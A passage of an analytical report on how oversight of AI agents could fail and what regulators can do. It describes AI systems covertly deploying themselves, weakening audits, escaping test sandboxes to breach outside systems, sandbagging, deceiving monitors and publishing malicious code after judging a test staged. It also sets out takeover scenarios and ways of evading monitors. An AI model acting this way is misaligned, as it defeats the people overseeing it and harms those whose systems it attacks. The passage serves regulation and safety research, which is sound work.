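In Kasirzadeh's scenario, by 2040 AI has polluted public debate, made household devices insecure, expanded surveillance and eliminated many jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, riots break out, and years of accumulated distrust make it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into wars while governments are too absorbed in their own crises to cooperate.

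This resembles the overload example at 4,000 agents, where earlier growth means a smaller shock can end compliance. But the scenario is a poor illustration of Kasirzadeh's claim that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, because blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A local power failure with the same consequences would be a better example, because it would show that accumulated damage had made the society vulnerable to a small shock.

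In Ajeya Cotra's sequence, the break comes early and out of sight, when agents establish a covert deployment inside an AI company. The group then recruits newer and more capable models and weakens the systems that might detect it. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to AI, until the group controls the company's operations and the development of its future models. By then governments and armed forces may depend on those models, and the group could seize power openly. In August 2026, Cotra thought agents would probably be able to establish such a deployment within six months, but she gave no date for a takeover.

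The group would have to stay undetected through the slow middle part. If a monthly audit had a 10% chance of finding it, it would have a 28% chance of going undetected for a year. If it weakened the audits so that their chance of finding it halved every three months, that would double to 56%. Newer models would also have to cooperate with the group, and the July intrusion suggests that some would refuse. Delegation helps the group by giving it more access and leaving fewer people who could notice it.

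EleutherAI puts a similar process into equations and finds that it need not include a sudden event at all. Its model concerns the AI labour that goes into building new AI. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct later systems, while uncooperative labour makes later systems harder to oversee. If *u* is the uncooperative share of AI labour, it changes at the rate

*u*′ = γ(*U* / *F* − *u*),

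where *U* is new uncooperative labour, *F* is all new labour and γ reflects how quickly new systems replace old ones. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of in years. New uncooperative labour is

*U* = (1 − *x*)[*k*(1 − *u*) + *jh* + *ru*].

Here *k* is the rate at which cooperative AI produces uncooperative labour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and *j* is the same rate for people. The amount of human labour relative to AI labour is *h*, which shrinks as AI labour grows. The term *r* is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. Overseers prevent a share *x* of the total, given by

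*x* = *s* / (*b* + *s* + *e*),

where *s* is the stock of problems they have fixed, *b* is the stock they have found but not fixed, and *e* is the stock that escapes detection. These stocks change according to

*b*′ = *M* / *F* − ρ*b* − *b*,

*s*′ = ρ*b* − *s*,

*e*′ = *E* / *F* − *e*.

People and cooperative AI produce new monitoring, *M*, and fix known problems at rate ρ. New ways of escaping detection, *E*, come from uncooperative AI and from automation itself, since larger and faster systems are harder to check. The model therefore has a feedback loop in which a larger share of uncooperative AI weakens oversight, which lets that share grow further.

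Under EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share of labour rises from 5% to about 25% and stays there. As this happens, the share of uncooperative labour that overseers prevent falls from about 28% to 19%, according to the model's equations. EleutherAI treats an uncooperative share above 10% as high risk, and several changes to its estimates would bring the share below 10% or push it well above 25%.

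| Change to the central estimates | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Half as much leakage from cooperative AI | Below 10% |
| Uncooperative labour reproduces at less than 70% of the cooperative rate | Below 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Below 10% |
| Known problems fixed about six times as fast | Below 10% |
| Known problems fixed more slowly than estimated | Full takeover |

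The central estimates also assume that all misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself in later systems, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. The list of factors that would change the 25% figure is therefore much more informative than the figure itself.

EleutherAI concludes that failure is "generally smooth, but not necessarily slow". In simulated futures where the uncooperative share ends above 20%, the median one crosses that level about 1.4 years after AI labour starts contributing as much to AI development as human labour does. The fastest quarter cross it within about five months of that point. A sudden rise in leakage would make the failure abrupt, but the model normally holds leakage constant.

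This result is only weak evidence against a collapse through overload, because the equations are smooth partly by construction and, as EleutherAI acknowledges, the model doesn't include the possibility that the cooperative side runs out of capacity. But the model does give reason to doubt that a feedback loop always produces hysteresis. With the central estimates, starting with a smaller uncooperative share does not change the long-run outcome, whereas in the overload example the starting point can determine it.

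EleutherAI's simulations offer some support for the idea of a trigger. When leakage and self-reproduction were allowed to vary over time, the share of simulated futures that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and extreme the variations were. A temporary spell of bad conditions could do lasting damage, and good spells added little safety.

### Does the mixed view predict anything?

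The mixed view is not much use to a regulator because it fits both a sudden collapse and decades of erosion without one. Almost any collapse has slow causes and an event that came just before it, so a supporter can explain a sudden failure by pointing to earlier erosion. If enforcement erodes for decades without collapsing, they can say that the tipping point is still ahead.

Kasirzadeh's account is open to this criticism because it does not specify how much damage is critical. She answers the objection that accumulated effects are too complex to predict by saying that the complexity is a reason for detailed monitoring and simulation. That is a sensible research plan, but until someone carries it out, her account cannot predict how much damage would cause a collapse. Cotra's sequence is more specific because it starts with an ability she expects agents to have by early 2027. The later steps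 are harder to test, since an audit that finds no covert deployment might have missed one.

The overload model makes two testable predictions. The first is that the sanction probability will fall well before violations become more common. A sudden break caused by a jump in capability would not require that earlier decline, but gradual erosion could also produce it. The second is that violations will stay high after enforcers regain their earlier capacity. That result would count against a smooth decline, in which compliance would recover with capacity, but not against a break in which agents have escaped or altered their monitors.

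The best way to distinguish overload from both alternatives is to compare the effects of equal shocks under different workloads. In the example, a week of 60 extra violations has no lasting effect on compliance among 2,000 agents but ends it among 4,000. If only the agents' capability mattered, the workload before the shock should make no difference. If erosion were smooth, a heavier workload should make the damage somewhat worse, but compliance should recover after the shock.

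The evidence from 2026 does not settle which prediction is right. At the software company, people commented on a smaller share of the code, and the revert rate did not rise. The overload model predicts this pattern before a collapse, but the same pattern would appear if human comments had become less necessary. In the July intrusion, agents regained internet access within days of OpenAI's repairs. This looks a little like hysteresis, but a simpler explanation is that the repairs left other routes open. OpenAI's staff had also seen the alerts and misjudged them, so a shortage of investigators does not explain why the tests continued.

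Researchers could test the model more directly by running groups of agents under a fixed number of inspections. They could cause the same number of extra violations in groups of different sizes, then stop and see whether compliance returned. Vaid's experiments with networks of 256 agents suggest that this is feasible, although it would show how agents respond to sanctions, not how the companies behind them do. If compliance recovered in every group as soon as the extra violations stopped, even when inspectors were close to their limit, the case for a tipping point would be much weaker.

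## Warning signs on each path

Most regulators will have to judge whether enforcement is failing from records of violations, test results and agents' activity, because few will have run controlled experiments. Gradual erosion, a capability jump and a joint defection would leave different traces in those records, but an agent that waits for its chance to defect might leave almost none.

### Signs of gradual erosion

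The most direct sign of erosion is a fall in the share of violations that end in a sanction. In the overload example, this share starts to fall months before compliance does. An agency knows how many violations it sanctioned but has to estimate how many occurred. Suppose its inspectors find 60 violations in a quarter, complaints reveal 40, and 12 appear on both lists. Complaints caught 12 of the inspectors' 60, or 20%. If they also caught 20% of all violations, the 40 violations from complaints imply a total of about 200, and 20 sanctions would mean that 10% of violations were sanctioned. If both methods find the same blatant cases and miss the same subtle ones, the estimate of 200 is too low and enforcement looks better than it is.

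Longer detection times are another warning sign, but more thorough searching can also lengthen them. In late July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its model Claude had reached real systems on the internet, the earliest in April. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes the review, which uncovered unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Because Anthropic searched its old runs, it recorded a detection delay of about three months. A company that never did so would report shorter delays. Regulators can avoid this problem by planting violations and timing how long overseers take to find them, provided the planted violations resemble real ones.

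A regulator can also record who finds each breach. Victims sometimes find breaches themselves, as Hugging Face did in July. If they find a growing share, overseers may be losing their ability to detect violations. But the victims' share could also fall because victims have stopped noticing breaches. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it uses AI to defend itself, and that a less well-defended organisation could have suffered more damage. The share is therefore useful only with an estimate of how many breaches nobody finds.

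Waivers (formal permissions to depart from a rule) are easy to count, but the count can mislead. One waiver for a service that handles half of a state's prescription renewals matters more than 50 for small pilots, so a regulator should weight each waiver by the activity it covers and note whether it expires. Utah's waivers came with conditions and reporting duties, but an official who quietly stops enforcing a rule files no paperwork, so the number of waivers could fall while erosion gets worse.

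The share of checks that AI does without a person is also easy to measure where companies keep logs. At the software company that doubled its output, a measure like this would have changed a lot within two years. But a rise in this share doesn't necessarily mean that enforcement has weakened, because AI may catch more violations than the people it replaced. To tell whether it has, a regulator would need to know whether people can still recognise the AI checkers' mistakes, and how many of the checkers run on the same model as the agents they check.

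Journalists mostly report the raw number of incidents. *Scheming in the wild*, by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, counted 65 incidents in posts on X in the month from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026, 4.9 times as many. Posts that its first filter flagged as possible incidents rose only by a factor of 1.7, so growing interest in the subject probably does not explain the whole increase. However, the comparison does not correct for how many more agents people were using.

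The centre's observatory then logged more than 300 cases in July, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). If the observatory was still counting the same way, July was roughly level with the month to 12 March, and June's count was unusually low. A regulator would have seen a crisis or a plateau depending on which month it compared with July.

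A backlog of uninvestigated cases may be a better sign of overload than the number of incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by late September. A company can create such a backlog by searching old records more carefully, so its size alone is weak evidence of overload. A backlog whose oldest cases keep getting older is more worrying, because it suggests investigators cannot keep up.

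### Signs of a capability jump

A regulator worried about a jump can watch for test scores close to the maximum. If agents get 100 chances to slip a forbidden action past a monitor, one model might succeed 97 times and its successor 99 times. The successor may be only slightly better, or it may be able to defeat much stronger monitors than the one in the test. The regulator could track how many tests of dangerous abilities have a best score above 90%, and how long models take to reach that level on each new test.

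Uuk and colleagues warn that models may have seen public test questions during training, so a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. A model may also deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Models may even reach the maximum score on a test without affecting enforcement, if the ability it measures does not help an agent evade humans.

Failed attempts to get past a barrier may give earlier warning. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had run into the same barrier as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and had given up. An evaluator who logged those abandoned attempts would have known that only a lack of skill or persistence was keeping agents contained. There is no such warning if an agent doesn't try until it expects to succeed.

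The most relevant measurement is the capability margin itself. Evaluators could have each new model try to hide known violations from the monitors that banks and agencies use, then record the share that the monitors catch. A drop from 90% to 60% between releases would be hard to dismiss. The result depends on how well the evaluators draw out the model's abilities, and they can run the test only after the model exists, when its developer may already be using it internally. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

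### Signs of joint defection

Agents that plan together usually have to exchange messages. A company can list its approved channels and count connections outside them. An OpenAI team could have done this when it noticed unapproved messages in May. But a log of direct messages would miss much of what agents do. The agents in Hugging Face's systems took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days and kept track of their work through public text-sharing and file-drop sites. Unapproved messages can also be harmless, such as when two agents share a fix for a broken tool. Agents that respond to the same trigger don't need to communicate at all.

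Similar conduct by separate agents can reveal that kind of risk. Suppose two agents face the same opportunities to break a rule, and each breaks it in 10% of trials. If they act independently, both will break it in about 1% of trials. If both break it in 8%, whatever leads one to misbehave usually leads the other to misbehave too.

This measure is misleading if the agents merely faced similar conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology asks whether similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic mean that both had crossed the same capability threshold. It also notes that all the incidents involved disabled safety filters, some route to the internet and no real-time monitoring. Those shared conditions could explain much of the resemblance. To separate the two explanations, evaluators would have to give agents from different developers the same opportunity under varied conditions.

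The third sign is that agents behave differently in tests than in use. Evaluators can measure this difference by replaying real tasks as tests, or by removing clues that a situation is artificial. Agents may behave better when they think they are being tested, but they can also behave worse. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude reasoned that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "not okay", then concluded that its surroundings were staged and published it. The package ran on 15 real systems. A regulator should therefore look for a gap in either direction. Even a large gap may have an innocent cause, such as test tasks being harder than customers' tasks.

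### When recovery slows

Some tipping points may give a warning that people can detect without knowing the cause. Near certain tipping points, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, an effect known as critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) reviews the evidence, with examples such as lakes and past climate changes.

A case backlog roughly illustrates how this could look in enforcement. An agency that can close 100 cases a week and receives 80 new ones clears a backlog of 100 in five weeks. With 95 new cases a week it needs 20 weeks, and with 99 it needs nearly two years. The agency keeps up with new cases in all three situations, so only the slower recovery shows how little spare capacity it has left.

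To see why statistics can pick this up, let *x* be how far the violation rate is from its usual level in a given week. A simple model is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *a* *x*ₜ + εₜ,

where *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains a week later and εₜ is a new random disturbance. As *a* approaches 1, each week increasingly resembles the one before, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. Old disturbances also pile up on new ones, so the rate swings more widely. If the new disturbances have a variance of 1, the variance of *x* is 1 / (1 − *a*²).

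| Share remaining after a week (*a*), also the autocorrelation | Weeks for a disturbance to shrink to a tenth | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 5.3 |
| 0.98 | 114 | 25 |

A regulator could calculate both statistics from weekly figures without knowing where the tipping point is. But distinguishing an autocorrelation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with reasonable confidence takes about 126 weeks of data before the change and another 126 after it, nearly five years in total. Developers release new models every few months, so the system would change many times in that period. Variance can also rise just because outside disturbances have become larger.

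Some collapses happen without recovery slowing first. Scheffer and co-authors recognised that a large shock can tip a system that is still far from its tipping point. The overload example also gives no such warning. Because most of its agents have the same 40% threshold, a small rise in violations changes nobody's behaviour and disappears the following week, whether there are 2,000 agents or 4,900. A regulator who looked only for slow recovery would miss that the largest shock compliance can survive has fallen from 150 extra violations to five.

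The method is also unsuited to agents that choose when to act. Lakes do not try to deceive the biologists who monitor them, but an agent preparing a treacherous turn could keep its violations at the usual level until the day it defected. Observers therefore could not tell from a steady violation rate whether an agent was safe or deceiving them.

### Would a warning shot come first?

A failed attempt to escape human control would be easier to interpret than a change in variance. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It argues that people should not expect one from a superintelligence, because an AI that capable would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to stop it. Any disaster that people survived would probably involve a much weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies might argue that the world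 needed better AI for defence.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, expects weak or mistaken AI systems to attack early and spoil the plans of more capable ones. In a toy simulation, 1,000 hostile systems each estimate how many years they need to prepare. Their estimates are centered on the correct answer, ten years, with a standard deviation of two years. The most overconfident system attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years. With only ten systems, the first attack most often comes at about 7.5 years.

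The simulation's result depends on how many systems guess independently. Each system has an even chance of guessing ten years or more, so the chance that none attacks too early is about one in 1,000 with ten systems and one in eight with three. But 1,000 copies of one model might all make the same estimate, and they would then have the same even chance of being ready as a single system. titotal assumes that developers will train AI systems in very different ways, but the cost of training pushes companies towards a few shared models. The argument also fails, as titotal acknowledges, if an AI goes from harmless to overwhelming too quickly for weaker AIs to reveal the danger.

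A third possibility is that failed attempts will come but people will disagree about what they mean. *If Anyone Builds It* also argues that people can explain away early escape attempts because they happen only some of the time and in contrived tests, and that each later attempt is only slightly worse than the last and no longer counts as news. The reaction to the incidents in the summer of 2026 fits this fairly well. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology complained that analyses of the incidents either were very alarmist or greatly played down their severity.

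One remedy is to agree in advance on what would count as serious. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a scale from Level 0, where nobody has observed any worrying behaviour, to Level 5, where control has fundamentally failed. They look for seven kinds of behaviour:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
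- pursuit of a goal that fitted training but fails elsewhere
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

Level 2 covers isolated incidents outside the laboratory. Level 3 includes cases where two of the behaviours occur together, and the criteria for Level 4 include three in a single case.

The scale does not make clear whether an incident must meet all of a level's criteria or only one, so two careful officials could rate the same facts very differently. In August, the institute rated the summer's incidents at Level 2. But it found three of the behaviours in AISI's most serious case, in which an agent used false identities to push malicious code, and a reader who treated that criterion as sufficient would have chosen Level 4.

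The scale also fits erosion better than a sudden break, because it tracks a climb through several levels. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, and they acknowledge that developers may already have deployed a system widely by the time it reaches Level 4. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes models that become steadily more deceptive while "appearing normal most of the time". But a patient agent could go straight from Level 1 to Level 5.

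The three views could all be right about different agents. The incidents of 2026 show that some agents act before they can avoid being caught, but those agents were mostly trying to complete tasks, so we can infer little from their carelessness about an agent that wants power and is willing to wait. Warning shots are also more likely before a loss of enforcement than before human extinction. If an agent evaded a competition authority, people would still be alive to discover it, and they could treat it as a warning about other rules they can still enforce.

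### Can tests predict which agents will escape control?

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is meant to give a warning before any incident occurs. It treats loss of control as the product of three factors, which it divides into 13 aspects.

| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias towards AI, sycophancy |
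| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyber capability, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Monitoring evasion | Awareness of its situation, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage |

The overall score is the product of three factor scores, based on 29 tasks. A model with factor scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would get 0.12. A model with no misaligned motive therefore scores zero however capable it is, much as enforcement fails if any step it depends on fails. The 13 models tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

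Each model went through 400 simulated cases, 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios, to test whether the score predicted anything. The scenarios included sabotaging a rival agent and tricking another agent into sharing its access. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and a monitor built on GPT-4.1 missed it.

Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 between a model's score and its average failure rate (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). With only 13 models, the plausible range, by a standard calculation, is about 0.54 to 0.95. When Huang and colleagues compared individual scenarios as well as models, the correlation was 0.57, so the scores accounted for about a third of the variation. The scores may be good enough to decide which models to examine first, but not to clear one for use.

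GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often because it had a stronger tendency to evade monitoring. On average, models scored much higher at recognising their situation (0.71) than at acting on it through sandbagging (0.18) or sabotage (0.21). For a regulator, a rise in the sandbagging and sabotage scores would be more alarming than another rise in the recognition score.

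Huang and colleagues built each simulated scenario from the same aspects they had measured, so the simulations were not independent of the score. Some scenarios also pushed the model towards misconduct. In one, the agent had instructions to keep a secret copy of malicious code. The results therefore show which models go along with a harmful set-up and hide it. That matters if principals give illegal orders, but it is weaker evidence about agents that defect on their own. A model that deliberately underperformed would get a lower capability score and look safer. The framework also ranks models without estimating when one might escape control or how many cases the enforcers could handle.

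The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues is more cautious about this line of research. It grades the evidence for eight properties that could help an agent escape control.

| Grade | Properties |
|---|---|
| Weakly plausible | Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, strategic deception |
| Speculative | Autonomous replication |
| Weakly implausible | Situational awareness |

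The review's overall verdict on loss of control is "weakly plausible". This grade reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. A risk could be very likely and still get this grade if researchers had studied it only in artificial settings. Strategic deception has the broadest support and is the only property that remains weakly plausible under stricter scoring. Under more generous scoring, deception and agency would rise to "highly plausible".

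Uuk and colleagues give several reasons why tests may not predict behaviour in use. Many experiments put a model in an extreme crisis or nearly tell it what goal to protect, so it may be playing a role. Most study one property at a time, although deception may become more dangerous when combined with the ability to replicate. Better evidence may also be impossible to collect responsibly, since nobody should let an agent try to copy itself across the real internet as a test.

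The review's grades go out of date quickly. Its strongest study of situational awareness found that models lacked it, but Huang and colleagues, using different tests, found high scores in newer models. The review also leaves out loss of control through excessive delegation, so its conclusion doesn't apply to that kind of erosion. To assess that erosion, regulators need records of institutions as well as tests of models.

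### How often would an alarm be right?

Even an accurate alarm will usually be wrong if the event it warns of is rare. Suppose a sudden break has a 1% chance of happening in any quarter, and an alarm sounds before 90% of breaks but also in 5% of quiet quarters. In 1,000 quarters, the alarm would catch nine of the ten breaks and also sound in about 50 of the 990 quiet quarters. Only nine of roughly 59 alarms, or about 15%, would be right.

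| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is right | Breaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 90% |
| Breaks have a 10% chance each quarter | 67% | 90% |
| False alarms in only 1% of quiet quarters | 48% | 90% |
| Two independent alarms must both sound | 77% | 81% |

An alarm that is right 15% of the time is still useful, because it raises the estimated risk from 1% to 15%. That could easily justify a week of extra audits, though perhaps not shutting down an industry. But staff will hear five or six false alarms for each real one and may start to ignore them, as the bank's engineers did when they switched off their alert.

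Requiring two alarms helps only if they fail for different reasons. If both rely on the same logs, and the second sounds in half of the quarters in which the first gives a false alarm, the chance that a double alarm is right falls from 77% to about 25%. If a regulator instead acted on any one of nine independent indicators, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would respond to a false alarm in 37% of quiet quarters.

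*Scheming in the wild* shows how a second automated check can make an alarm usable even when most of its alerts are false. The first filter was designed to let doubtful cases through, and it flagged 183,420 posts. A stronger AI model then examined these and classified 895 as credible reports, about one in 205, which left few enough for people to read closely. This works when reports can wait for a second check, but a break that takes hours may not leave time for one.

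The 90% in the example is the hardest figure to justify. A regulator can estimate the false-alarm rate from quiet quarters, if it is sure they were quiet, but no one has a record of past breaks to estimate how many an alarm would catch. The figure could be far lower for agents that behave normally until they act. If the alarm sounded before only 5% of breaks, the same rate as in quiet quarters, the chance of a break would be 1% whether or not it sounded.

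## Where regulators can intervene on each path

A regulator who waits for a reliable warning may have few options left when it comes. Most chances to prevent a sudden break come before anything has gone wrong, so the regulator has to impose real burdens to prevent an event that may never happen. Gradual erosion gives the regulator years in which to act, but each small loss of enforcement is only a weak reason to intervene.

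Suppose a principal complies with a rule as long as the probability of a sanction is above 10%, and that probability is now 30%. Businesses ask for a series of waivers, each of which would save them $1 million and lower the probability by one percentage point. Nineteen waivers would leave it at 11%, so an official who assessed them one at a time would find each harmless. Two more would bring it to 9%, and the principal would start to break the rule. Officials could avoid this by choosing a minimum, such as 15%, and refusing every waiver that would take the probability below it. They would have to estimate the probability first, but a rough estimate of the total effect is more useful here than a precise estimate for a single waiver.

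| | Sudden break | Gradual erosion | Slow decline that ends in collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| When action can work | Mostly beforehand | For years, though it gets harder as skills and records disappear | Before the tipping point, or afterwards with extra capacity |
| Main cost | Delayed products, even if no break was coming | Staff, reporting and slower approvals | Spare capacity that looks idle until a shock |
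| Who can act | Developers, cloud providers, national governments | Agencies, courts, buyers and insurers | Agencies and the legislatures that fund them |
| Can people reverse the measure? | Yes, but not recover the lost time | Easily, so a later official can drop it unnoticed | Yes, but the risk returns with the cut |

### Approval before a company uses its own model

Approval at release comes too late for some breaks. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in July, and Cotra's scenario begins with a covert deployment inside an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes principles for US legislation that would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government block either step. The AI Futures Project supports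 this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), although it expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature.

Approval before internal use does not cover the testing that comes first. Evaluators have to run a model to find out what it can do, and the July agents escaped during such a test. Regulators would therefore need to approve the test environment before evaluators run the model in it. A developer could show, for example, that the environment can hold an older model that has escaped from weaker environments.

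A regulator can withdraw an approval for internal use within hours if the model is still only on the company's machines. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, so the decision to publish deserves the most caution.

### Limits on reliance on one model

Bank supervisors and public purchasers could limit how many critical services depend on one AI model. Suppose 20 regional payment systems run on the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that disables it. If five systems instead ran on each of four unrelated models with the same fault rate, the yearly chance of at least five systems failing would rise from 1% to almost 4%, but the chance of all 20 failing in the same year would drop from 1% to one in 100 million.

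Supervisors would accept more small failures to avoid a very large one. This only works if the models fail for different reasons. Four products adapted from the same underlying model might all have the same flaw, so supervisors would have to count underlying models, not vendors.

A limit on a vendor's share of the work also makes it easier to punish the vendor. The tax office in the earlier example is no longer willing to suspend its vendor once the vendor handles more than half the returns, so a 40% limit would keep the office willing to do so. The limit is much easier to introduce before one vendor dominates, because afterward the office would have to move work away from a system it depends on.

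### How much time a pause buys

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the delay.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Most of the work that leads to new capabilities continues in Anthropic's other research. Other measures would postpone dangerous capabilities for longer.

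| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before a new model may do AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points |
| Capabilities research limited to 15% of computing power | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

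Amodei proposed the 60–90-day wait as a legal requirement, and Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that even the longer wait has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The estimate for limiting computing power comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), which proposes that independent auditors check how companies use their computers. These figures are not independent of one another, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean published through the project.

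The value of a pause also depends on more than how long it postpones the next model. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the pause could prevent a break even if the next model arrived on almost the same date. Suppose a bank needs 40 days to adapt its monitors to a new model. If it got access to the model at the start of a 60-day wait before release, it would be ready in time. With a 14-day wait, it would be exposed for 26 days. Without early access, it would be exposed for 40 days however long the wait lasted.

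How far a company or country falls behind by pausing depends on who else pauses. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown.

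A US law could remove the disadvantage among American companies but not relative to Chinese ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they could learn from or steal would be less capable. That would reduce the disadvantage, but by an unknown amount. Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", while the AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

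A pause that covers releases but not research could make a sudden break more likely. If a company held back three successive models while continuing its research, regulators who see only released models would face the combined improvement all at once.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

If officials wait until an AI system is causing harm to work out whether they may stop it, they will probably act too late. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in July to settle that question in advance. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order those companies to slow, suspend or stop a system after certain incidents.

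The logistics company in the earlier case, whose scheduling agent nobody could turn off, would not have to keep a working off switch, because it only uses an AI system and does not sell access to one. But if the agent ran on a large AI company's model, the AI company would have to be able to cut off the agent's access. The bill would also have the department consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system or moving its users to an earlier version.

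Graduated measures matter because alarms are often wrong. If only 15% of alarms are right, a shutdown that costs $100 million is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than about $670 million of harm in a real emergency. For a slowdown that costs $10 million, the threshold is about $67 million. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that an order could interrupt businesses that depend on the model, so the cost of a usable switch includes backup systems.

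The bill has several weaknesses as protection against a sudden break:

- The department could issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident had occurred. A credible threat would not be enough.
- Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, while the July agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only a few days.
- The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) points out, the July intrusion began in a test of an unreleased model.
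- A company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If officials treated each new model as a separate technology, the newest models would be exempt just when a jump in capability was most likely.

Penalties for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to switch off its main product. The department could also ask the attorney general to go to court, which would probably be the stronger threat.

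In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. If it doesn't, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but Lieu will then be in the leadership of a Democratic majority.

### Reporting near misses

To detect gradual erosion, regulators need reports of smaller events than the ones that would trigger an emergency order. Suppose a serious incident happens once every two years, with about 50 near misses for each one. If both rates doubled, a regulator who hears only of serious incidents would need many years to notice. A regulator who also received reports of near misses would see their yearly count rise from about 25 to about 50, far more than chance would normally explain.

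The threshold in California's SB 53 is too high to clearly cover the July intrusion. OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, but The Next Web reports that the company would limit covered incidents to conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the unapproved messages that an OpenAI team noticed in May, which offered a better chance to prevent the attack.

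Companies have reason to hide near misses if a report could lead to a fine. US aviation has reduced this problem since 1976 by having pilots send confidential reports to NASA instead of the regulator. The regulator then waives penalties for many unintentional violations if pilots report them promptly. Under a similar system for AI, regulators would give up some sanctions in exchange for information. The system should exclude deliberate violations, or companies could report them to escape punishment.

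Lower thresholds also produce more reports than officials can read. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, discusses this problem among others. It supports the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own risk controls and publish evidence, and the government checks their claims. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that take over AI research. The state would also have to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by importance.

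The study's approach suits erosion better than a sudden break, because evidence from one year can improve the rules in the next. It depends on checks that California has barely begun to make. If the state relies on companies' reports without the staff to verify them, it may learn of a decline only from the companies with the most reason to play it down.

### Independent investigation

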